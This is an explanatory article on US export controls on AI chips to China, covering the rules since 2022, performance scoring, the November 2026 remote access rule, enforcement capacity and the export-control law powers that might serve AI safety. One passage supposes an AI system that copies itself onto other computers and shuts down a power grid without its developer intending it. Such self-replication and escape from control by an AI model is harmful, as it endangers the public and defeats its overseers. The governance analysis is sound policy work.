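# US chip export controls against China as infrastructure for AI safety

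## What are the US chip controls, and why might they matter for AI safety?

The US chip controls are export restrictions, aimed mainly at China, on the most capable AI chips and on the machines and memory used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, issued the first of them in October 2022 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since November 2026, they have also covered chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad.

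The official reason for the controls is national security. Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI through accident, misuse or loss of human control, think the controls could also support international agreements on dangerous AI systems. Governments that can track and withhold chips might one day be able to monitor, or even limit, the development of those systems. Others in the field think controls aimed at a rival make such agreements harder to reach.

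### Why chips matter

Developers train an AI model by running a learning algorithm over a large body of data, and the model improves fairly regularly as they use more computing power, or compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes found in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, a gain of less than a hundredfold over the same period. Developers made up much of the difference by buying more chips and wiring them together. By early 2024 a leading cluster held tens of thousands of chips and drew as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and companies have since built far larger ones. Serving the finished model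 to millions of users takes even more compute. Amazon's cloud division estimated that 90% of its AI workload came from running models rather than training them.

Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or steal a trained model as a file if they get access to it. Chips are physical goods, so officials can count them, measure their performance and deny them to a buyer. Officials can also use satellite images to find most of the data centres that house them, although an owner could hide one underground, and the images don't show what the chips are computing.

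A few companies also control most of the supply of AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres, the type of chip on which most AI runs. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. AI chips also carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the same package, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A step in a supply chain with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can deny the product to others. Some of these suppliers are foreign, but the United States extends its rules to foreign goods made with American technology and has pressed allies to add their own.

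Restricting compute is still an imperfect way to control AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised systems with dangerous abilities need little compute, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the amount needed for a given ability.

### The rules since 2022

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of high-end AI chips, of parts for supercomputers and of equipment for making advanced chips.
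- 17 October 2023: BIS revises the limits and catches chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under them.
- 13 January 2025: In its last week in office the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covers some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
- 13 May 2025: The Trump administration drops the Diffusion Rule two days before companies would have had to comply, as the law firm note Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.
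- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that the United States will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
- 13 January 2026: With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials begin to judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, where they had presumed refusal.
- 19 November 2026: The remote access rule takes effect, requiring a licence for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule.

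The government has explained the controls in similar terms throughout. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the first rules, officials wrote that China used such chips "to produce advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction", to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. When they eased the rules for the H200, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". The text of the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives the aim as to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced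 computing power based on U.S. technology" against American interests. Among the dangers on its list are better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, which since September 2026 has been the administration's name for all AI and does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

Safety researchers share some of these concerns, especially about weapons of mass destruction. But the dangers in these official statements all come from hostile governments using AI deliberately. They don't include the danger of an AI system escaping the control of its developers, including American developers.

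### The dual-purpose argument

The case for treating the chip controls as infrastructure for AI safety depends on three claims: the controls will last because they are based on national security, governments can reuse their parts for safety, and their side effects do not cancel the safety gain. The support for each claim comes from different people, who often had other goals.

The claim that the chip controls will last rests on the observation that governments will take steps for national security that they would not take for safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI policy as a whole should be treated as a matter of national security. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.) The paper expects a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want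 the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because neither side could check whether the other was complying. It does not predict that the chip controls will last, which is a further inference from its argument.

Recent history gives the inference some support. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring AI companies to report their largest training runs and share safety test results. The 2024 Republican platform promised to scrap it (Winter-Levy, *The AI Export Dilemma*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The chip controls survived the same change of government. The Treasury and the National Security Council even wrote the latest extension, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

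Like the other controls, the Diffusion Rule rested on national security, but no one ever enforced it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the controls have expanded since 2022, though "in fits and starts". Both descriptions fit the timeline, and which one matters more depends on whether a safety regime needs the controls to stay steady or only to exist.

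The literature on reuse is the most detailed. Sastry and colleagues group the possibilities by what they would let a government do. It could see who is building advanced AI, through an international registry of chips or reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. It could steer compute towards beneficial projects, or change the overall pace of progress. It could also enforce rules, for instance with hardware limits on how many chips can link together, or with digital locks that several parties must open before a risky training run begins. The nineteen authors disagree on which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

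Hendrycks and colleagues describe how ordinary export licensing could grow into such a system. A company selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a strong record of compliance might earn an exemption, provided they notify officials of every resale or move. Officials would then have an inventory that inspectors could check against the chips in a data centre, and a shortfall would suggest smuggling. Chips could also help verify their own location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known landmarks. This method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to show whether a chip is in the right country. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could introduce the scheme quickly because BIS already runs a licensing office. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls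 on AI Chips* adds that manufacturers would have a commercial reason to build in safety and security features if a chip's export rules depended on them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes guarding AI chips like enriched uranium, to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. The US rules of 2022 to 2026 target China, but the paper treats China as a possible partner in securing chips. Its approach to China relies mainly on deterrence, with each power able to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. It also expresses the hope that strict American safeguards would encourage China to guard its own chips. As a precedent, it cites the American programme that helped secure Russia's nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

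Defenders of the controls mostly respond to concerns about side effects by arguing that China would have done the damaging things anyway. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates China's plan to replace American chips to about two years before Trump first took office, though it grants that Beijing redoubled the effort after American sanctions on the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) adds that Chinese firms need more chips and more power to match American performance, and that China cannot quickly replace the whole supply chain as long as it is denied access to the chokepoints. Both arguments are about winning a competition. They bear on safety only if a slower China makes the world safer, perhaps because American developers could then be more cautious, though the controls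 don't require them to be.

### Three objections

Some people concerned with AI safety raised doubts about the controls within a week of the first rules. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them write, poppinfresh (2022) asked whether the controls would make war more likely and whether they would hamper cooperation on other global dangers. One commenter, Geoffrey Miller, thought Beijing would see the rules as a sign that Washington believed it was in an arms race, and that this was likely to make China invest more.

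This is the objection from race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to take more risk because each fears the other will get there first. The same reasoning can favour export controls. Winter-Levy reports the argument that a race between two countries already tempts both to cut corners, and that selling large clusters to more countries would add competitors and leave everyone less room for testing. This argument supports withholding chips from third countries more clearly than from China, which is already in the race.

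Another worry is that China will become self-sufficient, since controls give leverage only while it needs US chips. Another commenter on the 2022 post, aogara, guessed that the rules would set Chinese AI back by a few years but would also give up influence that Washington might later have used to press for safety standards, and could not tell which effect was larger. Relaxing the controls may not bring that influence back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that Beijing can now approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of Chinese chips. China also has leverage of its own, and Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* points to Beijing's countermeasures in critical minerals and rare earths.

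Critics also object that the controls are suited to competition and little else. Unlike an agreement to slow AI development, which would bind both countries and let each check on the other, the controls bind only China, on terms that the US sets and can change alone. They place no limit on how much compute an American company uses to train a model. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that US policy has yet to settle what end state the controls should bring about, or how to measure success. If Washington has not decided what would end the restrictions, it is hard to see what it could offer China in return for restraint.

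### Who backs the controls, and why

The coalition behind the chip controls contains people who want quite different things from them. For China hawks the purpose is lead time. Winter-Levy, who interviewed dozens of officials, executives and analysts in late 2024, places them in a long line of security officials who have tried to preserve American advantages in militarily useful technology. To them a delay in Chinese AI is worth having for its own sake, and they resist relaxation. When Trump opened the way for the H200, Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the decision "nuts", as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports. (That essay's own case for looser controls rested on the view that AI progress had levelled off, which events in 2026 have refuted.)

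Safety advocates value lead time only for what developers and governments do with it. They disagree about method. Some favour strict controls to keep the number of competitors small. Others, according to Winter-Levy, would use exports as a bargaining tool, selling chips to countries that accept safety and security standards in return. That approach requires both the power to refuse sales and a willingness to make some.

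Protectionists want American buyers served first and more production at home. The terms on which the United States reopened sales in January 2026 show these aims most clearly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the American market. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States. The government also raised tariffs on semiconductors of the same performance class at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A protectionist can accept this arrangement because American customers come first and the surplus earns money abroad, but a hawk would object that advanced chips are still going to China.

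The three groups can agree on a licensing office, better tracking of chips and penalties for smugglers. They would disagree about a coordinated slowdown, an agreement between at least the United States and China to limit or pause frontier AI development, with checks on compliance. Many safety advocates would see such an agreement as the best use of the controls, but hawks would have to give up the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

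## How do the controls work today?

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia, which plans to rent most of them to a software company in Beijing. Nvidia has released much faster chips since the H100 came out in 2022, but analysts still use the H100 as a unit of compute. Until November 2026 the server maker could probably have shipped the order without a licence. It now needs one because of where the chips are going and, separately, because of who will use them.

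### Scoring the chip

The exporter starts by finding the chip's entry in the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods. Advanced AI chips have the entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them have 4A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of each operation)

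A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Training or running a model consists mostly of these operations. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so TPP is the chip's usual speed rating, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. BIS uses the chip's speed on ordinary data, not the doubled figure Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

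Since October 2023 the main threshold has been a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. Some chips below that threshold also need a licence because they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by silicon area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from more, smaller chips.

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
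|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | about 2,400 | about 4,000 |
| A100 | 624 | about 5,000 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | about 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | about 4,800 |
| B200 | 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with fast memory and a TPP low enough to fall under the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it anyway in 2025, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. When officials relaxed the policy on the H200 in January 2026, they set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

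### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, so the server maker could have the order assembled in Asia and sent to Malaysia without it ever entering the United States. American law would still apply because of the foreign direct product rule. The version for AI chips is in section 734.9(h) of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last rewrote in its *AI Diffusion Rule*. A chip made abroad falls under American jurisdiction if its performance puts it in the controlled categories and it is either the direct product of certain American technology or software or made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC and its competitors all use American design software and American machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip on the world market, whoever designed it. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on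 how its prohibitions apply to chips that Chinese companies develop themselves.

The rule once applied only to goods bound for certain countries. The Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide, and officials kept that change when they rescinded most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers this a major development.

Nvidia knows what its chips are for, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, has only a design file and a customer's name, and the customer may be a front for someone else. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by shifting the burden of proof to foundries, which must presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless they can show otherwise.

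It can do so if the designer is on a BIS-approved list or has an equivalent "authorized" status. For other designers, the foundry or a trusted packaging company, which mounts the finished silicon and connects it to memory, can attest that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The basic limit is 30 billion, and an H100 has 80 billion. The November 2026 rule narrows these alternatives for designers based, or with a parent company, in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A Chinese designer with an office in a third country will find it harder to have chips made on the basis of a packager's attestation.

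The government learns from this due diligence who is designing advanced chips before there is any product to sell, information that ordinary licensing would miss.

### Destination, buyer and licence

After classifying the chip, the exporter checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and other D groups contain countries that raise concerns about national security or missile proliferation. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of these countries or to Macau. Malaysia belonged to none of the relevant groups, so the imaginary order could have gone there freely until BIS added the country to the licence requirement by name.

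The exporter must also find out who is buying. A company counts as Chinese for this purpose if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so selling to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary requires a licence, just as selling to the parent would. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them a wide range of American goods. It added 142 names to the list in 2025. BIS now rarely grants licences for companies on the list. By its own count, it granted 16 between April and December 2025, and only for special situations such as winding down a business.

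If an export needs a licence under any of these tests, the exporter applies to BIS and states the type and number of chips, the buyer and the intended use. BIS usually consults the departments of State, Energy and War (formerly Defense). Officials review applications for some combinations of chip and buyer with a presumption of denial, which applicants can seldom overcome, and decide the rest case by case.

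A January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review of chip sales to China if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 and H200 meet both limits, and the B200 meets neither. But the policy covers only chips shipped from the United States. According to the Federal Register text, officials still presume denial when the same chips would go to China from another country, or when the buyer is a Chinese-owned company operating outside China. An H200 from Taiwan therefore has to go through the United States first to have a realistic chance of a licence for China. Exporters must also meet security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

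BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average, within the statutory benchmark of 90 days. Licences for chip companies' sales to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took longer, averaging 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Semiconductor Industry Association member figures reported in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That is about double BIS's overall average of 38 days in fiscal 2023, when it handled nearly 38,000 applications. The two averages cover different mixes of goods, so the slowdown for chips alone may be smaller or larger. BIS has little spare capacity, which matters for proposals to give it new duties.

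### The remote access rule

Chinese companies used to be able to get around these controls simply by renting the chips. BIS advised in 2009 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could lawfully buy H100s and let a company in Beijing use them over the internet.

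The rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by attaching a condition to the chips, without declaring that renting is an export. The new section 744.24 covers anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them between foreign countries or transfers them within one. They need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of the chips involved. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who ignores obvious warning signs cannot plead ignorance.

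The server maker in the example therefore has to ask its Malaysian customer who will rent the chips. The order of 1,000 H100s totals about 15.8 million TPP. If the data centre rents 700 of them to the company in Beijing and has no other such customers, it supplies 11.1 million TPP and stays below the limit. If it rents out 800, it supplies 12.7 million, which exceeds the limit, and the sale needs a licence under section 744.24.

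BIS adds up the compute across linked data centres, so an operator can't get round the limit just by dividing the chips between buildings. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a data centre starts to supply a Chinese customer with compute above the limit after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. The rule also suspends the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content, so it still covers chips inside a foreign-made server.

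Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these systems a smaller threat to national security.

Data centres that were already supplying such customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a strong threat to companies that plan to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less so to those content with the chips they have. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these older arrangements could be challenged.

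The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

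Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence. The exemption depends on regular reporting. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports by the exempt companies, while Morrison Foerster say the duty to report falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so section 744.24 would still apply if the American company rented more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

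All of this is in an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main points of dispute.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 760 H100s. It also allows about four of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, cabinets that each hold 72 newer chips with a combined TPP of roughly 2.9 million. BIS set the limit in TPP rather than in number of chips, so it allows fewer chips as they become faster.

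How large a model could a company train with 760 H100s? Each chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the format that developers have commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% of the top speed is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the calculation is:

760 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

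Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company would have done a little under a quarter of that. At the same rate, it would cross the threshold after about 385 days, or in half the time if it trained with 8-bit numbers throughout. The American limit therefore still allows developers to train such a model, but only slowly, and most would not want to wait a year for a model that competitors could train in days.

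The limit may restrict running models less than training them. BIS wants to restrict both, but the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to each data centre or linked group. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results continually, which is hard without linking the sites. Copies of a finished model can answer users from many largely separate sites. If BIS treats such sites as unconnected, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten data centres and stay below the limit at every one. Some newer training methods also use much of their compute to have a model generate trial answers, and developers can spread that work across sites more easily. Whether sites serving the same model count as unconnected will depend on BIS's guidance and the first disputes.

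### Checks after the sale

Once the chips have arrived, BIS relies on end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, a total that covers all controlled exports, not just chips. Only 54 took place before officials decided on a licence, fewer than one for every 500 applications. The other 1,786 came after shipment, when a bad result can lead to penalties but the goods may already be gone.

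Export control officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That works out at about 135 checks per officer in a year. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, which seems to predate the latest hiring, describes one officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia. That territory includes four of the five countries that BIS has now singled out as diversion concerns.

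BIS has grown since then. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs it, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that its enforcement unit has $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Kessler said that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

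Congress provided $235 million for BIS as a whole in 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, according to the trade lawyer Torres (2026). A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. This would be a much faster expansion than BIS has managed before. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, and that it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

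More money would pay for more visits, but BIS already catches some large violations through investigations. It imposed or helped to obtain about $324 million in penalties in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in South-East Asia. If the charges are true, the paperwork named buyers in permitted countries while the machines went elsewhere. An application can tell BIS who the declared buyer is, but officials have to go and look, or receive a tip, to learn that the declaration is false. (Estimates of how many chips have reached China this way vary widely.)

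Counting servers can expose smuggling, but to enforce the remote access rule, section 744.24, an officer has to establish how much computing power each customer gets and who ultimately owns that customer. This takes contracts, billing records and company registers, and the answer can change from month to month even if no chip moves. BIS puts the first responsibility on exporters and data centres, which must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

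### What officials can see

If companies comply, the government now has a fairly detailed record of the trade in AI chips with countries it worries about. Each application gives the types and numbers of chips, the buyer and the declared use. Reports on exempt American companies add some of this information for the five new countries, and the rule gives data centres with large Chinese customers a reason to identify themselves. In Malaysia or Singapore, these records could in time come close to the chip inventory that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

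BIS has much less information about chips inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Texas, there is no export to license. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres, so they do not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. AI chip sales to close allies generally do not require a licence either. An official looking for the world's largest training runs would find little in BIS's files about American developers, who conduct many of them.

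Even where the record is good, it covers only sales and customers, not how the chips are used. TPP measures what a chip could do in a second, and the figure of 2.3 × 10^24 operations is an estimate of what 760 chips could do in 90 days on a single training run. The same chips could be serving a chatbot, simulating the weather or standing idle, and an inspector counting servers could not tell which. The licence requirement depends on how much compute a customer gets and where its parent company is, and it is the same whether the customer is training a dangerous model or a harmless one.

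The exemption for recommender systems is a partial exception, because a data centre that relies on it has to know something about what its customer is computing, and BIS will need some way to check that it applies. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have covered trained models more directly, through a control category for the weights of certain advanced systems.

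## What could export control law do for AI safety?

BIS gets its authority to control chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act also lets it control software and technical knowledge, impose requirements on a single company by letter, blacklist foreign organisations and restrict what Americans help others to build. Each of these powers could have some use for AI safety, but most apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, and the act's stated purposes concern hostile use more than accidents.

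### Do accidents fit the statute's purposes?

ECRA's statement of policy, section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after officials have considered the effect on the American economy. Officials may restrict items that would harm American security by adding significantly to another country's military potential, or restrict exports to advance foreign policy or fulfil international obligations. Congress added a longer list of purposes. Several concern what a recipient might do with the goods, such as making weapons of mass destruction, committing terrorism or running a threatening military programme. Others include preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights and carrying out international agreements.

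It is harder to justify preventing accidents under these purposes than stopping a terrorist from using a model to design a pathogen. Suppose a civilian company abroad trains a system that copies itself onto other computers and shuts down a power grid, though nobody at the company intended it. The act covers disruption of critical infrastructure only by activities "undertaken specifically to cause" it. If the company has no military customers, the clauses on military programmes don't obviously apply either.

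Officials could often get around this, because a system able to shut down a grid by accident could probably also do it on command. They could control it as a potential weapon, which would also give some protection against accidents. But the control would then depend on who receives the system, while the risk of an accident depends more on how carefully its developer built and tested it.

Foreign policy and international agreements offer a better legal footing. A president could declare that preventing loss of control over AI is an aim of American foreign policy. If the United States joined an agreement on dangerous AI systems, export controls that carried it out would fall squarely within the act's purposes. (BIS already has duties of this kind under the Chemical Weapons Convention.)

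An older statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, came closer to ordinary safety regulation. ECRA repealed most of it, but the U.S. Code still includes its finding about exports "hazardous to the public health and the environment". The finding covered goods that the United States had banned or severely restricted at home, and the stated concern was the country's reputation as a trading partner. A similar clause for AI would have little effect until the United States restricted dangerous models domestically.

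At least one export rule mentions accidents. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, quotes a memorandum by President Biden warning that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacked sufficient protections. But BIS based its case for the controls on malicious users, theft and diversion to hostile countries.

### A fast law with little review

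ECRA is attractive to anyone who wants a safety rule soon because it is already law, has an agency to run it, and has no expiry date. Congress let some of its predecessors lapse, according to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a note in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

Export control law also lets the government act quickly. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing the final version. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts most work under ECRA from that procedure, although the president must tell two congressional committees in advance about changes to the export regulations. The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. The public then had four months to comment, and companies had the same four months before they needed to comply.

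The same section removes the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that officials violated its constitutional rights or went beyond the statute, but it will probably lose. Cremean describes how FedEx challenged strict liability for restricted goods in its customers' parcels, arguing that it could not police the contents of every package. A federal court dismissed the case in 2020, finding that the burden was economic and that the rules were rationally connected to a legitimate government interest. An appeals court agreed in 2022.

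A safety rule with a plausible national security rationale would therefore probably survive in court. But officials could also invoke safety against a company they disliked, and the company would have little recourse. The exemption applies to dropping a control as well as imposing one, so a safety group that wanted to stop BIS from abandoning a useful rule would find it at least as hard to sue.

### Listing a dangerous technology

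BIS can add an item to the Commerce Control List under its general powers without first seeking public comment. Congress also created a separate process, in 50 U.S.C. § 4817, for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An advisory committee helps identify technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years, and officials can draw on classified information. In principle, they could use this process to control a technique for building self-improving AI before it spread.

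The process is slower than others under ECRA because it has its own comment period. Officials must also consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would work. The State Department must then propose the control to the relevant international export control groups. If a group has not adopted it after three years, officials may decide whether national security justifies the United States keeping the control on its own.

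Listing a technology can take years, as it did with AI. In 2018 BIS named AI as one of fourteen categories of technology it might control, and commenters objected that the categories were too broad. Cremean finds that officials then concentrated on hardware and issued only narrow controls on AI software. She thinks this was sensible because broader software controls would have been ineffective. BIS did not control the most advanced general models until January 2025, more than six years after the 2018 notice.

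### The short life of entry 4E091

The Diffusion Rule added an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models to the Commerce Control List. BIS wanted to control weights because a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Someone who steals the weights can skip the expensive training. They can also run the model without the developer's restrictions, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out.

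The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order. Under the assumptions used earlier for 760 H100s, a developer would need to run about 32,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it. Sending the weights of such a model to any country would require a licence, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that officials would refuse every application by default.

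According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies with headquarters in the most trusted countries could store weights abroad, in data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries, if they met strict standards for cybersecurity and physical security. BIS also extended its jurisdiction to some weights produced abroad. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS gave cloud companies inside the United States a warning sign, which is a foreign company's American subsidiary wanting them to train an advanced model and hand over the weights.

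The entry could have made theft harder, which matters for safety as well as national advantage. It would have done much less about how models behave, because a developer could still train a dangerous system in Texas and use it there without a licence. The entry also covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. A developer who published the weights for anyone to download would fall outside it, although publication spreads a model much further than a single export does.

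Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, but only by press release, so its entry remained in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to decide whether the press release counted as a rule.

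BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. It had earlier said the rule would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI. BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The remote access rule of 19 November 2026 deleted entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. The entry had been on the list for 22 months, including 18 after the government publicly disowned it.

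### Conditions on a licence

Licence conditions may be the most useful of these tools for safety, because BIS can ask for something in return for permission. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code allows BIS to impose conditions on both American and foreign parties, and to suspend or revoke the licence later. BIS can also demand any information it needs to carry out the act.

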